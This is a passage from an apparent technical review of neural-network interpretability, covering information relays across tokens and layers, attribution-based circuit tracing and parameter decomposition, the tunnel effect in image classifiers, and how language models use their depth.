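These experiments show that the original layers can do more after a small edit than they do by default. Much of this ability seems to come from the pretrained model. The same training procedure extended the chains to 10.2 lines in a version of OLMo trained on 84 billion tokens, and to 23.7 lines in a version trained on 336 billion. Both versions followed fewer than two lines without the edit.

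The gain is smaller on programs unlike those used in training. Mixing the lines of the two chains lowered accuracy on 24 lines to 76.5 percent, and adding a third chain lowered accuracy on 16 lines to 58.0 percent. Jin and colleagues trained new edits for questions that require several facts from a text. These edits worked best in early layers, where they raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 52.9 to 64.3 percent. This fits the idea that an edit must act early enough for later layers to use it, but Jin and colleagues did not trace a relay in those questions.

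### Words split into several tokens

Relays also operate within single words. Models often split a word into pieces, and the position of the last piece has to collect information from the others before it can represent the whole word. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) took words that Llama 2 7B normally treats as one token and split them artificially, for example "table" into "ta" and "ble". They measured how closely the last piece's vector near the end of the network matched the vector for the unsplit word.

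When a word is split into two pieces, attention in layer 1 carries most of the information from the first piece to the second. The researchers paired words with the same second piece, such as "po-or", which the model reassembled well, and "err-or", which it did not. Copying the layer's attention output at "or" from the first word to the second closed 53 percent of the gap in similarity to "poor". Doing the same for ordinary two-word phrases closed only about 6 percent of the gap on a similar measure.

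In longer words, the middle pieces act as relays. To show this, Busigin and Pinter used pairs of words that differed only in their first piece. They replaced the vector at one middle position in the successful word with the vector from the same position in the other word. The middle piece was the same in both words, so any damage had to come from changing the information that position carried about the first piece.

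In five-piece words, each middle position mattered only within a window of two or three layers, which started about one layer later for each successive position. The second piece had its largest effect at layer 2 in both three-piece and five-piece words. The timing therefore depends on a piece's place in the word, not the word's length, as one would expect if the signal moves from piece to piece.

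Replacing all the middle positions together lowered the similarity by up to 9 percent in three-piece words and 21 percent in five-piece words. Even a complete loss would lower it by only about 55 percent, since the similarity in the two-piece pairs was about 0.95 for the right word and 0.43 for the wrong one. In five-piece words, the joint drop was 1.6 times the sum of the separate drops, because each middle position partly makes up for the loss of another.

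The relays also reduce the number of layers needed. Closing 80 percent of the gap required the layers up to layer 2 for two-piece words and up to layer 6 for six-piece words. Going from two to three pieces added about three layers, but each further piece added less than one.

Busigin and Pinter found the same division of labour between attention and feed-forward networks in 12 models, though at different depths. Six models with rotary position encoding, which makes attention depend on the distance between tokens, closed 80 percent of the gap for two-piece words by layers 1 to 3. Five models that learn a separate vector for each absolute position did not reach that level until layers 5 to 10. The models also differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that the encoding is the cause. The method could not cover rare names and technical terms that a model always splits, because they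 have no single-token version to compare with.

### When images and sound take the indirect route

A model that receives an image or a recording can read it directly when producing the answer, or first gather the relevant content at the tokens of the question. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that vision-language models use both routes, and that which one they use depends on the task, the data and the prompt's wording. The text tokens held enough information to recover the answer even in tasks that the models normally solved by direct reading. A route can therefore be available without being used, as with the backups in Qwen3-VL-8B.

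In *Direct or Mediated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared how four audio models transcribe speech with how they answer multiple-choice questions about speech, music and other sounds. They used attention knockout in windows of five layers to block one of three connections: from audio to prompt, from prompt to answer, or from audio directly to the answer.

For transcription, blocking the direct connection from audio to answer generally did the most damage. For questions, the two connections through the prompt generally mattered more. The audio-to-prompt connection tended to matter in earlier layers and the prompt-to-answer connection in later ones. The sizes and depths of the effects varied between models, and Step-Audio-R1 also depended strongly on the prompt-to-answer connection for transcription. The difference between tasks makes sense because a transcript needs a new piece of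 the recording for almost every word, while answering a question may take only one fact about the whole recording.

Joining two recordings end to end also hurt transcription much less than question answering. The rate of wrongly transcribed words rose by at most 1.3 percentage points. Audio-Flamingo-Next recognized 96.7 percent of single spoken commands, but correctly answered only 43.7 percent of questions about which commands occurred in a joined recording and where.

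Yet linear probes on that model's prompt tokens identified the commands in the joined recordings with up to 80.5 percent accuracy. The information had reached the relay, but the model often failed to use it. The two percentages are not directly comparable because each probe identified one command in a known half of the recording, while the questions also covered order and location. Zhang and colleagues ran their knockouts on ordinary recordings that the models handled well, so they did not locate where processing of the joined recordings failed.

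## Mapping whole routes through a transformer by attribution

Patching and attention knockout require a new run of the model for each connection or group of connections tested, so using them to map everything that led to one prediction can take thousands of runs. Attribution instead uses the activations from a single run to calculate how much each component contributed to each vector. Researchers can then link the large contributions into a map from the prompt to the predicted token.

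### Scoring the contributions to a vector

Ferrando and Voita (2024), in *Information Flow Routes*, use the fact that every vector in the residual stream is a sum. They split each attention head's output into one term per source token. Each term is the token's vector after the head's linear transformations, multiplied by the attention weight. They keep each feed-forward network's output as a single term.

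If y = z₁ + … + zₘ is such a sum, the importance of zⱼ is its share of the total proximity to y:

proximity(zⱼ, y) = max(‖y‖₁ − ‖zⱼ − y‖₁, 0)

importance(zⱼ, y) = proximity(zⱼ, y) / Σₖ proximity(zₖ, y).

Here ‖y‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of y's entries. An entry of zⱼ raises the proximity if it has the same sign as the matching entry of y and is less than twice as large. It lowers the proximity if it has the opposite sign.

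For example, suppose that the stream has only two entries and that three contributions add up to y = (4, 2):

| Contribution | Vector | Distance from y | Proximity | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| old stream | (3, 1) | 2 | 4 | 0.57 |
| head A, reading "Mary" | (1, 2) | 3 | 3 | 0.43 |
| head B, reading "John" | (0, −1) | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Head B scores zero even though it lowered the second entry from 3 to 2, so the score misses components that work against the result. Large contributions that cancel each other can also score zero. If contributions of 5, −4.5 and 0.5 add up to 1, the first two score zero and the third gets all the credit.

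### Tracing back from the output

The search for routes has three steps:

1. Start with the last layer's vector at the position that makes the prediction.
2. Score every contribution to this vector and keep those above a threshold τ.
3. Repeat the second step for each vector that a kept contribution came from, until the search reaches the input tokens.

Ferrando and Voita used thresholds from 0.01 to 0.04. The search keeps or drops each connection based only on its share of the vector it enters. A contribution with a share of 0.1 in one vector therefore stays in the graph even if that vector has a share of only 0.1 in the next, where the original contribution's share is about 0.01.

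The method needs one forward pass and no second prompt. For 50 John-and-Mary prompts, it took 5 seconds, compared with 8 minutes for ACDC, an automated search based on patching. Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) built *LM Transparency Tool*, an interactive viewer based on the method, and tested it on models with up to 30 billion parameters. Users can change the threshold and click on a connection to see which heads were responsible for it.

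Attribution patching also avoids separate interventions. It estimates the effect of a patch by multiplying the change in an activation by the gradient of the output, so it can estimate many patches at once. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes it as a standard tool with several known failures, which can be expected because it uses a linear estimate of a nonlinear model.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) compared such methods on four tasks in *MIB*. They kept between 0.1 and 100 percent of a model's connections, highest-scoring first, and replaced the activations on the rest with those from another prompt. They then measured how much of the original logit difference remained. Gradient-based attribution and methods that optimize which connections to keep did best. They also tested information flow routes, which belong to neither group.

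### Which heads and layers recur

In GPT-2 small, the routes for the John-and-Mary task consisted largely of heads that earlier patching studies had found. They also included several heads outside the known circuit that were active for nearly every prompt. These additional heads dropped out when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the results for prompts with three different names.

The choice of comparison prompt also matters here. In another task, the model reads that an event lasted "from the year 1732 to the year 17" and must continue with a number above 32. Replacing the first year's last two digits with 00 reduced the importance of the heads that compare numbers, but replacing them with 01 hardly changed which heads were important, because the model still had to rule out 00.

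Ferrando and Voita then studied Llama 2 7B on 1,000 ordinary sentences, which patching could not have covered without a comparison prompt for each. Heads and feed-forward networks were more active in the lower layers, although the last feed-forward network was also very important. Two kinds of head stood out:

- Previous-token heads take more than half of their influence from the token just before, in at least 70 percent of cases. Almost all of them were by far the most important heads in their layers.
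- Subword-merging heads bring information from the earlier pieces of a split word to the later ones. They are in the lower layers, which fits Busigin and Pinter's interventions on split words in the same model.

Other heads matter only for certain kinds of text. The most important heads for addition were among the least important for ordinary sentences, and the model used still other heads for code and non-English text. Addition and subtraction shared most of their heads, but a few were active for only one.

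Unusually, the vector for the first full stop in a text passed up the residual stream nearly unchanged, because almost nothing contributed to it in most layers. Later tokens attended to the full stop much as they attend to the marker at the start of the text. This happened even when the full stop belonged to an abbreviation, as in "St. Thomas".

### Large contributions without information

A component can contribute most of a vector and still carry no information about the message. Importance describes one run, while information depends on how an activation varies with the message from run to run. Suppose that one component adds (10, 10) to a vector on every prompt. A second adds (1, 0) if the message is "yes" and (−1, 0) if it is "no":

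| Message | Sum | Importance of the constant component | Importance of the second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | (11, 10) | 0.952 | 0.048 |
| no | (9, 10) | 1 | 0 |

A threshold of 0.05 would remove the second component in both cases, even though it holds the full bit about the message, and would keep the constant component, which holds no information about it. M-information flow, which measures dependence on the message, would be one bit for the second component and zero for the constant one.

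Real models contain components of this kind. In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) drew an earlier type of flow graph for GPT-2, keeping only the strongest activations, and found neurons that are active in every forward pass. Subtracting the results for a comparison prompt removes such constant contributions, as it did with the extra heads in GPT-2 small. The difference shows only that the remaining heads contribute more for one kind of prompt, not what information they carry.

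Information can also act by changing the attention weights, which Ferrando and Voita treat as fixed. In the four-panel task, their method would credit the letter that Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads fetch, but not the pointer that determined where those heads attended.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or a feed-forward network may serve many purposes, so a route through one does not identify the information being carried. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore replaced the feed-forward neurons with learned features, many of which respond to something recognizable, such as the word "digital". These features belong to a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that they trained to imitate the model's feed-forward networks. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the imitated outputs of that layer and all later ones.

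Training penalizes both errors in the imitation and the activity of features, so few features are active at once. An average of 88 of 10 million features were active per token in an 18-layer research model, and 235 of 30 million in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's language models.

The research model's most likely next token stayed the same on only 50 percent of test prompts when the transcoder replaced its feed-forward networks. Ameisen and colleagues had chosen prompts that the original model completed correctly but with less than 80 percent confidence. To study one prompt, they add the difference between the feed-forward networks' output and the transcoder's imitation at every layer, and hold the attention weights and normalization scale factors at their original values. This "local replacement model" reproduces the original output exactly. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026)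 points out that it does so only for that prompt.

With these values fixed, the direct effect of feature s on feature t is linear:

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t),

where a(s) is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up all paths between the two features through the residual stream and the attention heads. If a "digital" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 to a feature that promotes the letter D, it contributes 2 to that feature's input. The incoming effects add up to the feature's total input, before the threshold that decides whether it is active.

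A graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections. To prune it, Ameisen and colleagues convert the effects entering each node into shares of their total absolute size. They then multiply the shares along each path from a node to the output and add up the products to get that node's total influence. Keeping the nodes that account for about 80 percent of the influence leaves roughly a tenth of them. This method takes the whole path into account, unlike the search for information flow routes.

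One prompt was "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which the research model continued with "DAG". The graph had three main paths, one each from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", which ran through features for the words' first letters to features that promote "DAG". For 36 + 59, the graph of Claude 3.5 Haiku showed one path that computed the final digit and others that estimated the size of the sum. These paths combined near the output to give 95.

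### What the replacement model leaves out

The corrections for imitation errors appear in the graph as error nodes, which affect other nodes but have no inputs of their own, so a route traced back to one stops there. When Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware written with scrambled spelling, nearly all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, so they could not trace what had activated the features behind the model's refusal.

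Two scores measure this gap. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to the prompt through features alone. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' direct inputs that does not come from errors, weighted toward influential nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the scores were 0.61 and 0.80. Transcoders that each imitate a single layer scored 0.37 and 0.78.

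More recent training methods have brought modest gains. On 100 prompts, *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) reports a replacement score of 0.617 for its new transcoder and 0.577 for a single-layer version with the same number of active features. The completeness scores were 0.902 and 0.894.

The graphs also do not explain the attention weights. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches the word "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but does not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt". On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph did not show how the model recognized 1945 as the correct answer.

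Ordinary attribution graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to decline a question, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a familiar name switched off the features for declining, the graph would not show them.

### Checking the graphs by intervention

Since the replacement model may work differently from the original, Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis. They test it by changing features in the original model and comparing the effects with those the graph predicts. In the addition example, they reversed the sign of the features for a final digit of 6. The model then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last place but kept the tens digit. Reversing the features for 9 gave 91, although adding 6 and 6 in the same way would give 92.

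In a broader test on 20 prompts, they removed every feature in turn and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graphs. The agreement weakens over longer distances. When they made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the resulting changes in the stream had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later, and the differences grew with each further layer.

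These interventions are only partly independent of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues kept the attention weights fixed in the tests, as they had in the graph, so neither included effects from changes in attention weights. Under this condition, the direct effect of one feature on another is almost guaranteed to match the graph, so the tests are mainly informative about whether the effects continue to later features. In the case studies, they also tried several ranges of layers for each intervention and reported the one with the largest effect.

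### Routes through the model's own weights

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, divide the model's weights instead of imitating its activations. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple parts:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … .

The decomposition splits the 24 matrices in the layers of a four-layer, 67-million-parameter language model into parts. Each part reads one direction of its input (v) and writes in one direction of its output (u). About 10,000 parts were in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

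A second network is trained to estimate how much the model needs each part, giving it an importance between 0 and 1 at every position. Removing unimportant parts, fully or partly and in any combination, should leave the output almost unchanged. Training therefore includes random removals and adversarial ones, which an optimizer selects to damage the output as much as possible.

The attribution from part c′ to part c is

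(gradient of c's activation with respect to that of c′) × (activation of c′) × (importance of c′).

Bushnaq and colleagues block the gradient through all other parts, so that it measures only direct effects. They also decompose the query and key matrices, so their routes include the parts that determine where the model attends.

Their first example was "The princess lost her crown". After "lost", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the smallest set of parts that preserves this prediction, in two ways. With adversarial removals during the search, 150 parts remained. When the search only had to work with all other parts switched off, just six remained. The probability of "her" then depended strongly on what happened to the other parts:

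| Parts in the graph | All others removed | Others partly removed at random | Others removed adversarially |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |
| 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |

The six-part graph is easy to read. Four parts carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", using attention in layer 3. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. But these six parts give "her" a higher probability than the whole model does, because removing everything else also removes the parts that favour other words. Both routes appear in the larger graph, so the smaller one is incomplete rather than wrong. Even the larger graph falls short of 0.586 under adversarial removal.

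Bushnaq and colleagues also removed parts from the original model. Removing the layer 3 part that writes gender information at "lost" changed the most likely next word from "her" to "his". They suspect that the model predicts "his" by default. In support of this, the six parts they found for "The prince lost his crown" also predicted "his" when run on the princess sentence.

In the second example, "< u , v >", the model has to close the angle bracket after "v". The full graph has 158 parts. Removing some of them from the original model had these effects:

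| Parts removed | Probability of ">" |
|---|---|
| none | 0.547 |
| the top feed-forward part in layer 3 | 0.158 |
| the top feed-forward part in layer 2 | 0.243 |
| both of these | 0.046 |
| attention output parts in layer 1 | 0.015 |
| attention output parts in layer 2 | 0.02 |
| attention output parts in layer 3, except one | 0.498 |

Removing the layer 2 attention parts raised the probability of ")" from 0.079 to 0.279. The model still predicted a closing bracket but no longer distinguished which kind, so these parts seem to carry information about the bracket type.

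The exception in the last row makes a large contribution that probably has little to do with the message. It has high attributions to many later parts, and removing it essentially destroyed the prediction. Bushnaq and colleagues think it mainly sets the typical size of activations, as a bias would, but neither its attributions nor the effect of removing it would show this.

The decomposition is also imperfect. When importance values determine how much of each part is kept, the model predicts text only about as well as the original did after 9 percent of its training. Longer adversarial searches still find combinations of supposedly unimportant parts whose removal ruins the output.

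### Faithfulness, cost and readability

| | Information flow routes | Attribution graphs | Parameter decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Units on the route | heads, feed-forward networks, token positions | learned features | parts of weight matrices |
| Attention weights | fixed | fixed | traced through query and key parts |
| Preparation | none | about 210 hours on an H100 chip for a model with 2 billion parameters | decomposition of the whole model |
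| Work for each prediction | one forward pass | one backward pass for each traced node | 2,000 to 4,000 optimization steps in the examples |
| Main check | agreement with patching studies | changing features in the original model | adversarial removal, and ablation in the original model |

Information flow routes require the least compute and are practical for choosing components to patch later, but a high score alone is little evidence of what a component causes or what information it carries. Attribution graphs give more specific hypotheses about that information, but the training they require takes up to an estimated 3,844 H100 hours for a model with 9 billion parameters. Parameter decomposition has passed the strictest tests of the three, but only in a very small model. Its routes also rely on gradients, which can underestimate an effect when an attention head already gives nearly all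 its weight to one token.

A pruned attribution graph often has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of connections, so researchers usually group related features by hand to make it readable. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026), which extends the method to the image-and-text model Gemma 3 4B, also relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes a way to automate part of the grouping.

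Making a graph simpler can make it less faithful. For the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", single-layer transcoders produced a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer features reduced this path to features in layer 1. But the longer graph showed Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the shorter graph omits part of the computation.

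## Layers that build a representation and layers that pass it on

In some deep image classifiers, the early layers do nearly all of the class separation, and the later layers compress the result and pass it on. *The Tunnel Effect* (Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues, 2023) calls the early layers the extractor and the later layers the tunnel. Many language models have a similar division near the middle, although their late layers still affect the output.

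### Finding the start of the tunnel

Masarczyk and colleagues trained three kinds of network to classify small photographs. The simplest was a plain network, in which each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer. VGG networks are convolutional, meaning each neuron responds to a small patch of the image. ResNets are also convolutional but have skip connections that add a block's input to its output, much like a transformer's residual stream.

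The researchers trained a linear probe on each layer to measure how accurately the classes could be read from it. They defined the start of the tunnel as the first layer where the probe's accuracy exceeds 95 percent of the network's final accuracy, and repeated the analysis with a 98 percent threshold.

| Network | Dataset | Start at 95 percent | Start at 98 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| plain, 13 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 4 | layer 5 |
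| VGG-19, 19 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 7 | layer 7 |
| VGG-19, 19 layers | CIFAR-100 | layer 8 | layer 8 |
| ResNet-34, 34 layers | CIFAR-10 | layer 20 | layer 29 |
| ResNet-34, 34 layers | CIFAR-100 | layer 29 | layer 30 |

On CIFAR-10, the last 12 layers of VGG-19 add less than 2 percent of the final accuracy. The boundary between layers that build the representation and layers that pass it on is less clear in ResNet-34, where a stricter threshold moves it by nine layers.

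A second measure, numerical rank, counts the directions in which a layer's activations vary appreciably. The singular values of the activations' covariance matrix are the variances along perpendicular directions, and the numerical rank is the number of values above a thousandth of the largest. If the variances are 100, 20, 5 and 0.01, the threshold is 0.1 and the rank is 3. In the tunnels of the plain network and VGG-19, the rank fell to roughly the number of classes.

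The third measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), measures the extent to which images that are close together in one layer are also close together in another. It equals 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation or a uniform change of scale. In a plain network with 12 hidden layers, the representation changed a lot in the early layers, but the tunnel layers were all similar to each other.

Inside VGG-19's tunnel, the representations of images in the same class move closer together while the centres of the classes move apart. This kind of clustering also produced the apparent compression in the information-plane graphs. It keeps the class easy to read from the representations but shrinks the other differences between images.

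### Depth, width and the number of classes

Adding layers to the plain network only lengthened the tunnel, which started at layer 4 whatever the depth. VGG-16 and VGG-19 both needed seven layers to build their representation of CIFAR-10. Width had a small effect in VGG-19, which needed eight layers at a quarter of its normal width and seven at normal or double width. ResNet-34 showed no consistent trend, as its tunnel started at layer 24 at quarter width, 20 at normal width and 24 at double width.

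More classes usually meant a longer extractor. ResNet-34's tunnel started at layer 9 when the network learned three or five of the ten classes in CINIC-10, another photograph collection, and at layer 17 when it learned all ten. The number of images seems to matter less. CINIC-10 has several times as many images as CIFAR-10, but VGG-19's tunnel started at layer 7 on both.

### Worse features for unfamiliar images

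The compression makes the tunnel's representations less useful for distinguishing new classes. Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10, then trained probes to distinguish ten CIFAR-100 classes that the networks had never seen. In most cases, the probes were most accurate at the last layer before the tunnel. Accuracy then fell through the tunnel along with the numerical rank.

The tunnel shrinks differences that do not help separate the original ten classes, but those differences may separate the new ones. Probe accuracy fell least on STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. The drop in accuracy means that less information is linearly usable, but mutual information has not necessarily fallen.

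### Why passing on is not idleness

Masarczyk and colleagues found that accuracy fell sharply when they reset the tunnel's weights to their values before training, even though a probe on the extractor is almost as accurate as the whole network. The drop surprised them because the tunnel's weights had changed much less during training than the extractor's.

The two results are compatible because a probe bypasses the tunnel, while the network's own output layer depends on the tunnel's output. Small changes can also compound across layers. Suppose a signal of 1 means "cat", ten layers in a row each multiply it by 1, and the output neuron needs at least 0.5. If resetting the weights changes each factor to 0.8, the signal arrives as 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The network then fails to output "cat" because the relay weakened the signal, even though the extractor computed the answer correctly.

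A tunnel can nevertheless work with more than one extractor. Masarczyk and colleagues trained VGG-19 on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, saving both parts of the network after each task. They then combined the parts:

| Extractor saved after | Tunnel saved after | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| first task | first task | 92.0% | 56.8% |
| first task | second task | 92.5% | 58.0% |
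| second task | first task | 50.7% | 93.7% |
| second task | second task | 50.8% | 93.9% |

Exchanging the tunnels hardly changed anything, so the network's forgetting of the first task happened in the extractor. This result depended on the tasks having equal numbers of classes. When the second task had fewer classes than the first, its tunnel did not work well for the first task.

The researchers also trained shorter versions of VGG-19 from scratch. These performed about as well as the original and forgot less, as long as they were no shorter than the original's extractor.

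### Networks with little or no tunnel

All these experiments used images of 32 × 32 pixels and at most 100 classes. Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, tested 64 networks under more varied conditions, using 8,604 linear probes. They measured the tunnel by its effect on unfamiliar data:

retained share = 100 × (probe accuracy at the second-to-last layer) / (probe accuracy at the best layer).

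If accuracy is 60 percent from the best layer and 48 percent from the second-to-last, the retained share is 80 percent. This definition can put the start of the tunnel in a different place. In one 17-layer network, accuracy on unfamiliar data began to fall at layer 9, but accuracy on the training classes reached 95 percent of its final value only at layer 14.

On average over eight unfamiliar datasets, 39 networks retained less than 80 percent, and only four retained at least 95 percent. Paired comparisons showed what made the difference:

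| Comparison | Retained share |
|---|---|
| training without and with random crops and flips | 64.3% and 78.4% |
| 11 and 17 layers | 89.2% and 69.4% |
| with and without shrinking the image in the first two stages | 64.9% and 84.4% |

The number of classes mattered more than the number of images here too. With the training set fixed at 10,000 images, going from 10 to 100 classes greatly weakened the tunnel. With 100 classes, going from 100 to 700 images per class had little effect. Higher resolution also helped, though its effect on the retained share was small.

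Harun and colleagues then examined eight widely used models pretrained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. Only the two versions of ResNet-50 had tunnels, and both were weak. The researchers therefore revised the hypothesis, proposing that the extractor grows with the diversity of the training data and can fill the whole network.

Their results from swapping tunnels contradict the earlier ones. They trained ResNet-18 on two tasks of 50 classes each. Replacing the first task's tunnel with the second's lowered accuracy on the first task from 74.4 to 54.3 percent with large images, and from 64.0 to 37.6 percent with small ones. These late layers had evidently learned something specific to their task. Separating 50 classes may need more specialized late layers than separating five, although the earlier experiments also used a different architecture.

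### Softmax temperature

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking Softmax*, offer an explanation for why some networks form a tunnel and others do not. The softmax function can include a temperature T, which divides each logit z:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ/T).

With logits of 2 and 0, the first class has a probability of 0.88 at temperature T = 1 but only 0.55 at T = 10. A high temperature therefore has the same effect as small logits, and in both cases the network has to make its logits much larger to give confident answers.

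A network can do this by aligning each layer's weights with the directions in which its input is already largest. Those directions then grow relative to the others at every layer. Suppose two directions start with equal variance, and each of ten layers doubles the first and leaves the second unchanged. The first ends up 1,024 times as large, so the numerical rank defined in 2023 no longer counts the second. This loss of rank tends to persist because the rank of a layer's weight gradient cannot exceed the rank of the activations entering it.

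Masarczyk and colleagues tested this by comparing ordinary training with training that started from smaller logits. In the table, "layers needed" is the share of layers before a probe reaches 99 percent of the last layer's accuracy, and "loss on unfamiliar data" is the relative drop from the best layer to the last.

| Network and dataset | Initial logits | Layers needed | Loss on unfamiliar data | Rank of the logits |
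|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 100% | 16% | 99 |
| ResNet-34, CIFAR-100 | smaller | 68% | 51% | 72 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | ordinary | 100% | 5% | 947 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-1K | smaller | 78% | 22% | 128 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | ordinary | 58% | 58% | 73 |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-100 | smaller | 58% | 53% | 45 |

Reducing the size of the logits gave the ResNets a tunnel. VGG-19 already had one, and Masarczyk and colleagues found that its logits are smaller than those of ResNets from the start. The temperature account therefore explains why the tunnel appeared in VGG-19 but not in the unmodified ResNets, which the 2023 experiments had left open. The account fits the results on width less well. Wider layers should produce larger logits and so weaken the tunnel, but widening VGG-19 had slightly lengthened it.

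In several cases, the rank fell far below the number of classes. A network can still separate all the classes, in principle with only two dimensions. If the classes lie around a circle, each can have the highest logit in its own direction, and large enough logits bring its probability as close to 1 as needed.

Compression also has a benefit. Networks with smaller initial logits were better at recognizing images from classes they had not learned. In one test, ResNet-18 was trained on CIFAR-10, and a method based on its activations had to pick out the CIFAR-100 image from a random pair, one from each dataset. It was right 88 percent of the time with smaller initial logits, compared with 78 percent after ordinary training.

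### Skipping layers in language models

A language model has to predict tens of thousands of possible tokens from very diverse text, so the results from small image datasets may not apply to it. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, tested its layers by intervention. They skipped one layer of Llama 3.1 70B at a time, so that the residual stream passed it unchanged, and measured how much this altered the work of every later layer. If layer l normally adds u to the stream and adds u′ after the skip, the relative change is

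‖u − u′‖ / ‖u‖.

They took the largest change over all tokens in ten grade-school maths problems, so that a layer would count even if later layers rarely used its result.

Skipping a layer in the first half of the network strongly changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed this much less, but affected the predicted probabilities about as much as skipping an early layer. Late layers therefore contribute to the output, but other layers make little use of what they add.

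Csordás and colleagues also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final step to the stream at an earlier layer to see which tokens the model would predict there. From around the middle of the model, these predictions rapidly approached the final ones. They conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-token probabilities.

A further test skipped a layer only at earlier positions and measured the effect on later ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect, apart from a few at the very top. What late layers write at one position is therefore of little use to later positions. Similarly, in Qwen3-8B, blocking attention between the lines of a chain of variable assignments did almost no harm after layer 22 of 36. But late layers may still read from earlier positions, as Qwen3-VL-8B's gaze heads do when they fetch a letter from the image.

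Csordás and colleagues found that harder questions did not shift computation to later layers. The average layer number, weighted by each layer's effect on later positions, did not increase with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of facts a question required. They also trained linear maps to predict the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. Layers at the same relative depth matched best, which suggests that the larger model spreads the same computation over more layers.

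This use of depth may not be inevitable. Small transformers trained from scratch on maths problems did use more layers for later steps. They used more of their layers on the answer when training did not also require them to predict the text of the question.

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the same transition in 12 Qwen 2.5 models, including versions trained for long step-by-step reasoning. They conclude that its relative depth hardly depends on model size, reasoning training or the difficulty of the task. Their measures disagree about where it is, however. For the 14-billion-parameter base model on an easy language task, the results were:

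| Sign of the transition | Relative depth |
|---|---|
| layers start to strengthen the stream's existing direction instead of opposing it | 58% |
| the logit lens's divergence from the final prediction falls below half its maximum | 85% |
| the logit lens shares more than 30 percent of its top five tokens with the final prediction | 96% |

By the second measure, one reasoning model had its transition at 7 percent depth on one task and 89 percent on another. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the logit-lens measures are unstable. There is good evidence that late layers do a different kind of work, but not that there is an exact boundary.

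The pattern extends beyond text. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found that skipping late layers had little effect on subsequent computation in most of the protein models it tested. In ESM3, one of those models, the earliest layers had the weakest effects.

### Many small, similar updates

A model might also use many layers to do roughly the same thing. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) measured the angle by which each layer turns the hidden state. In Pythia-410m, the first and last layers turned it by almost 90 degrees, while most middle layers turned it by much smaller angles that were similar to one another. This held for 99.6 percent of tokens. The hidden states of the rest, mostly the first tokens of documents, hardly changed in the middle layers.

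The average angle in the middle layers shrank roughly in inverse proportion to the model's depth. If extra layers added new stages of processing, a deeper model should instead keep the same early steps and add others after them. Successive updates also pointed in largely unrelated directions, so the layers did not seem to follow a smooth path.

Liu and colleagues propose that averaging across the layers reduces error, as averaging repeated measurements does. If each of ℓ layers makes an independent error with variance σ², the variance of the average is σ²/ℓ. Near its minimum, a model's loss grows with the square of the error, so the part of the loss due to limited depth should be proportional to 1/ℓ. They fitted about 200 published training results and found that this part was proportional to 1/ℓ^α, with α = 1.2 ± 0.3.

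The explanation was checked by training small residual networks to imitate deeper ones. When each layer of the deeper network had its own random weights, α was close to 1 and the updates looked like those in language models. When all its layers shared the same weights, which makes the path smooth, α rose to about 3 by the end of training.

The evidence for averaging is indirect, and two updates of similar size may carry different information. Liu and colleagues allow that layers may form groups with different functions, with averaging inside each group. When they repeated Meng and colleagues' causal tracing on Pythia-12b, they found two such groups, one that seemed to retrieve information about the Space Needle and a later one that seemed to extract "Seattle".

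### Small changes with large effects

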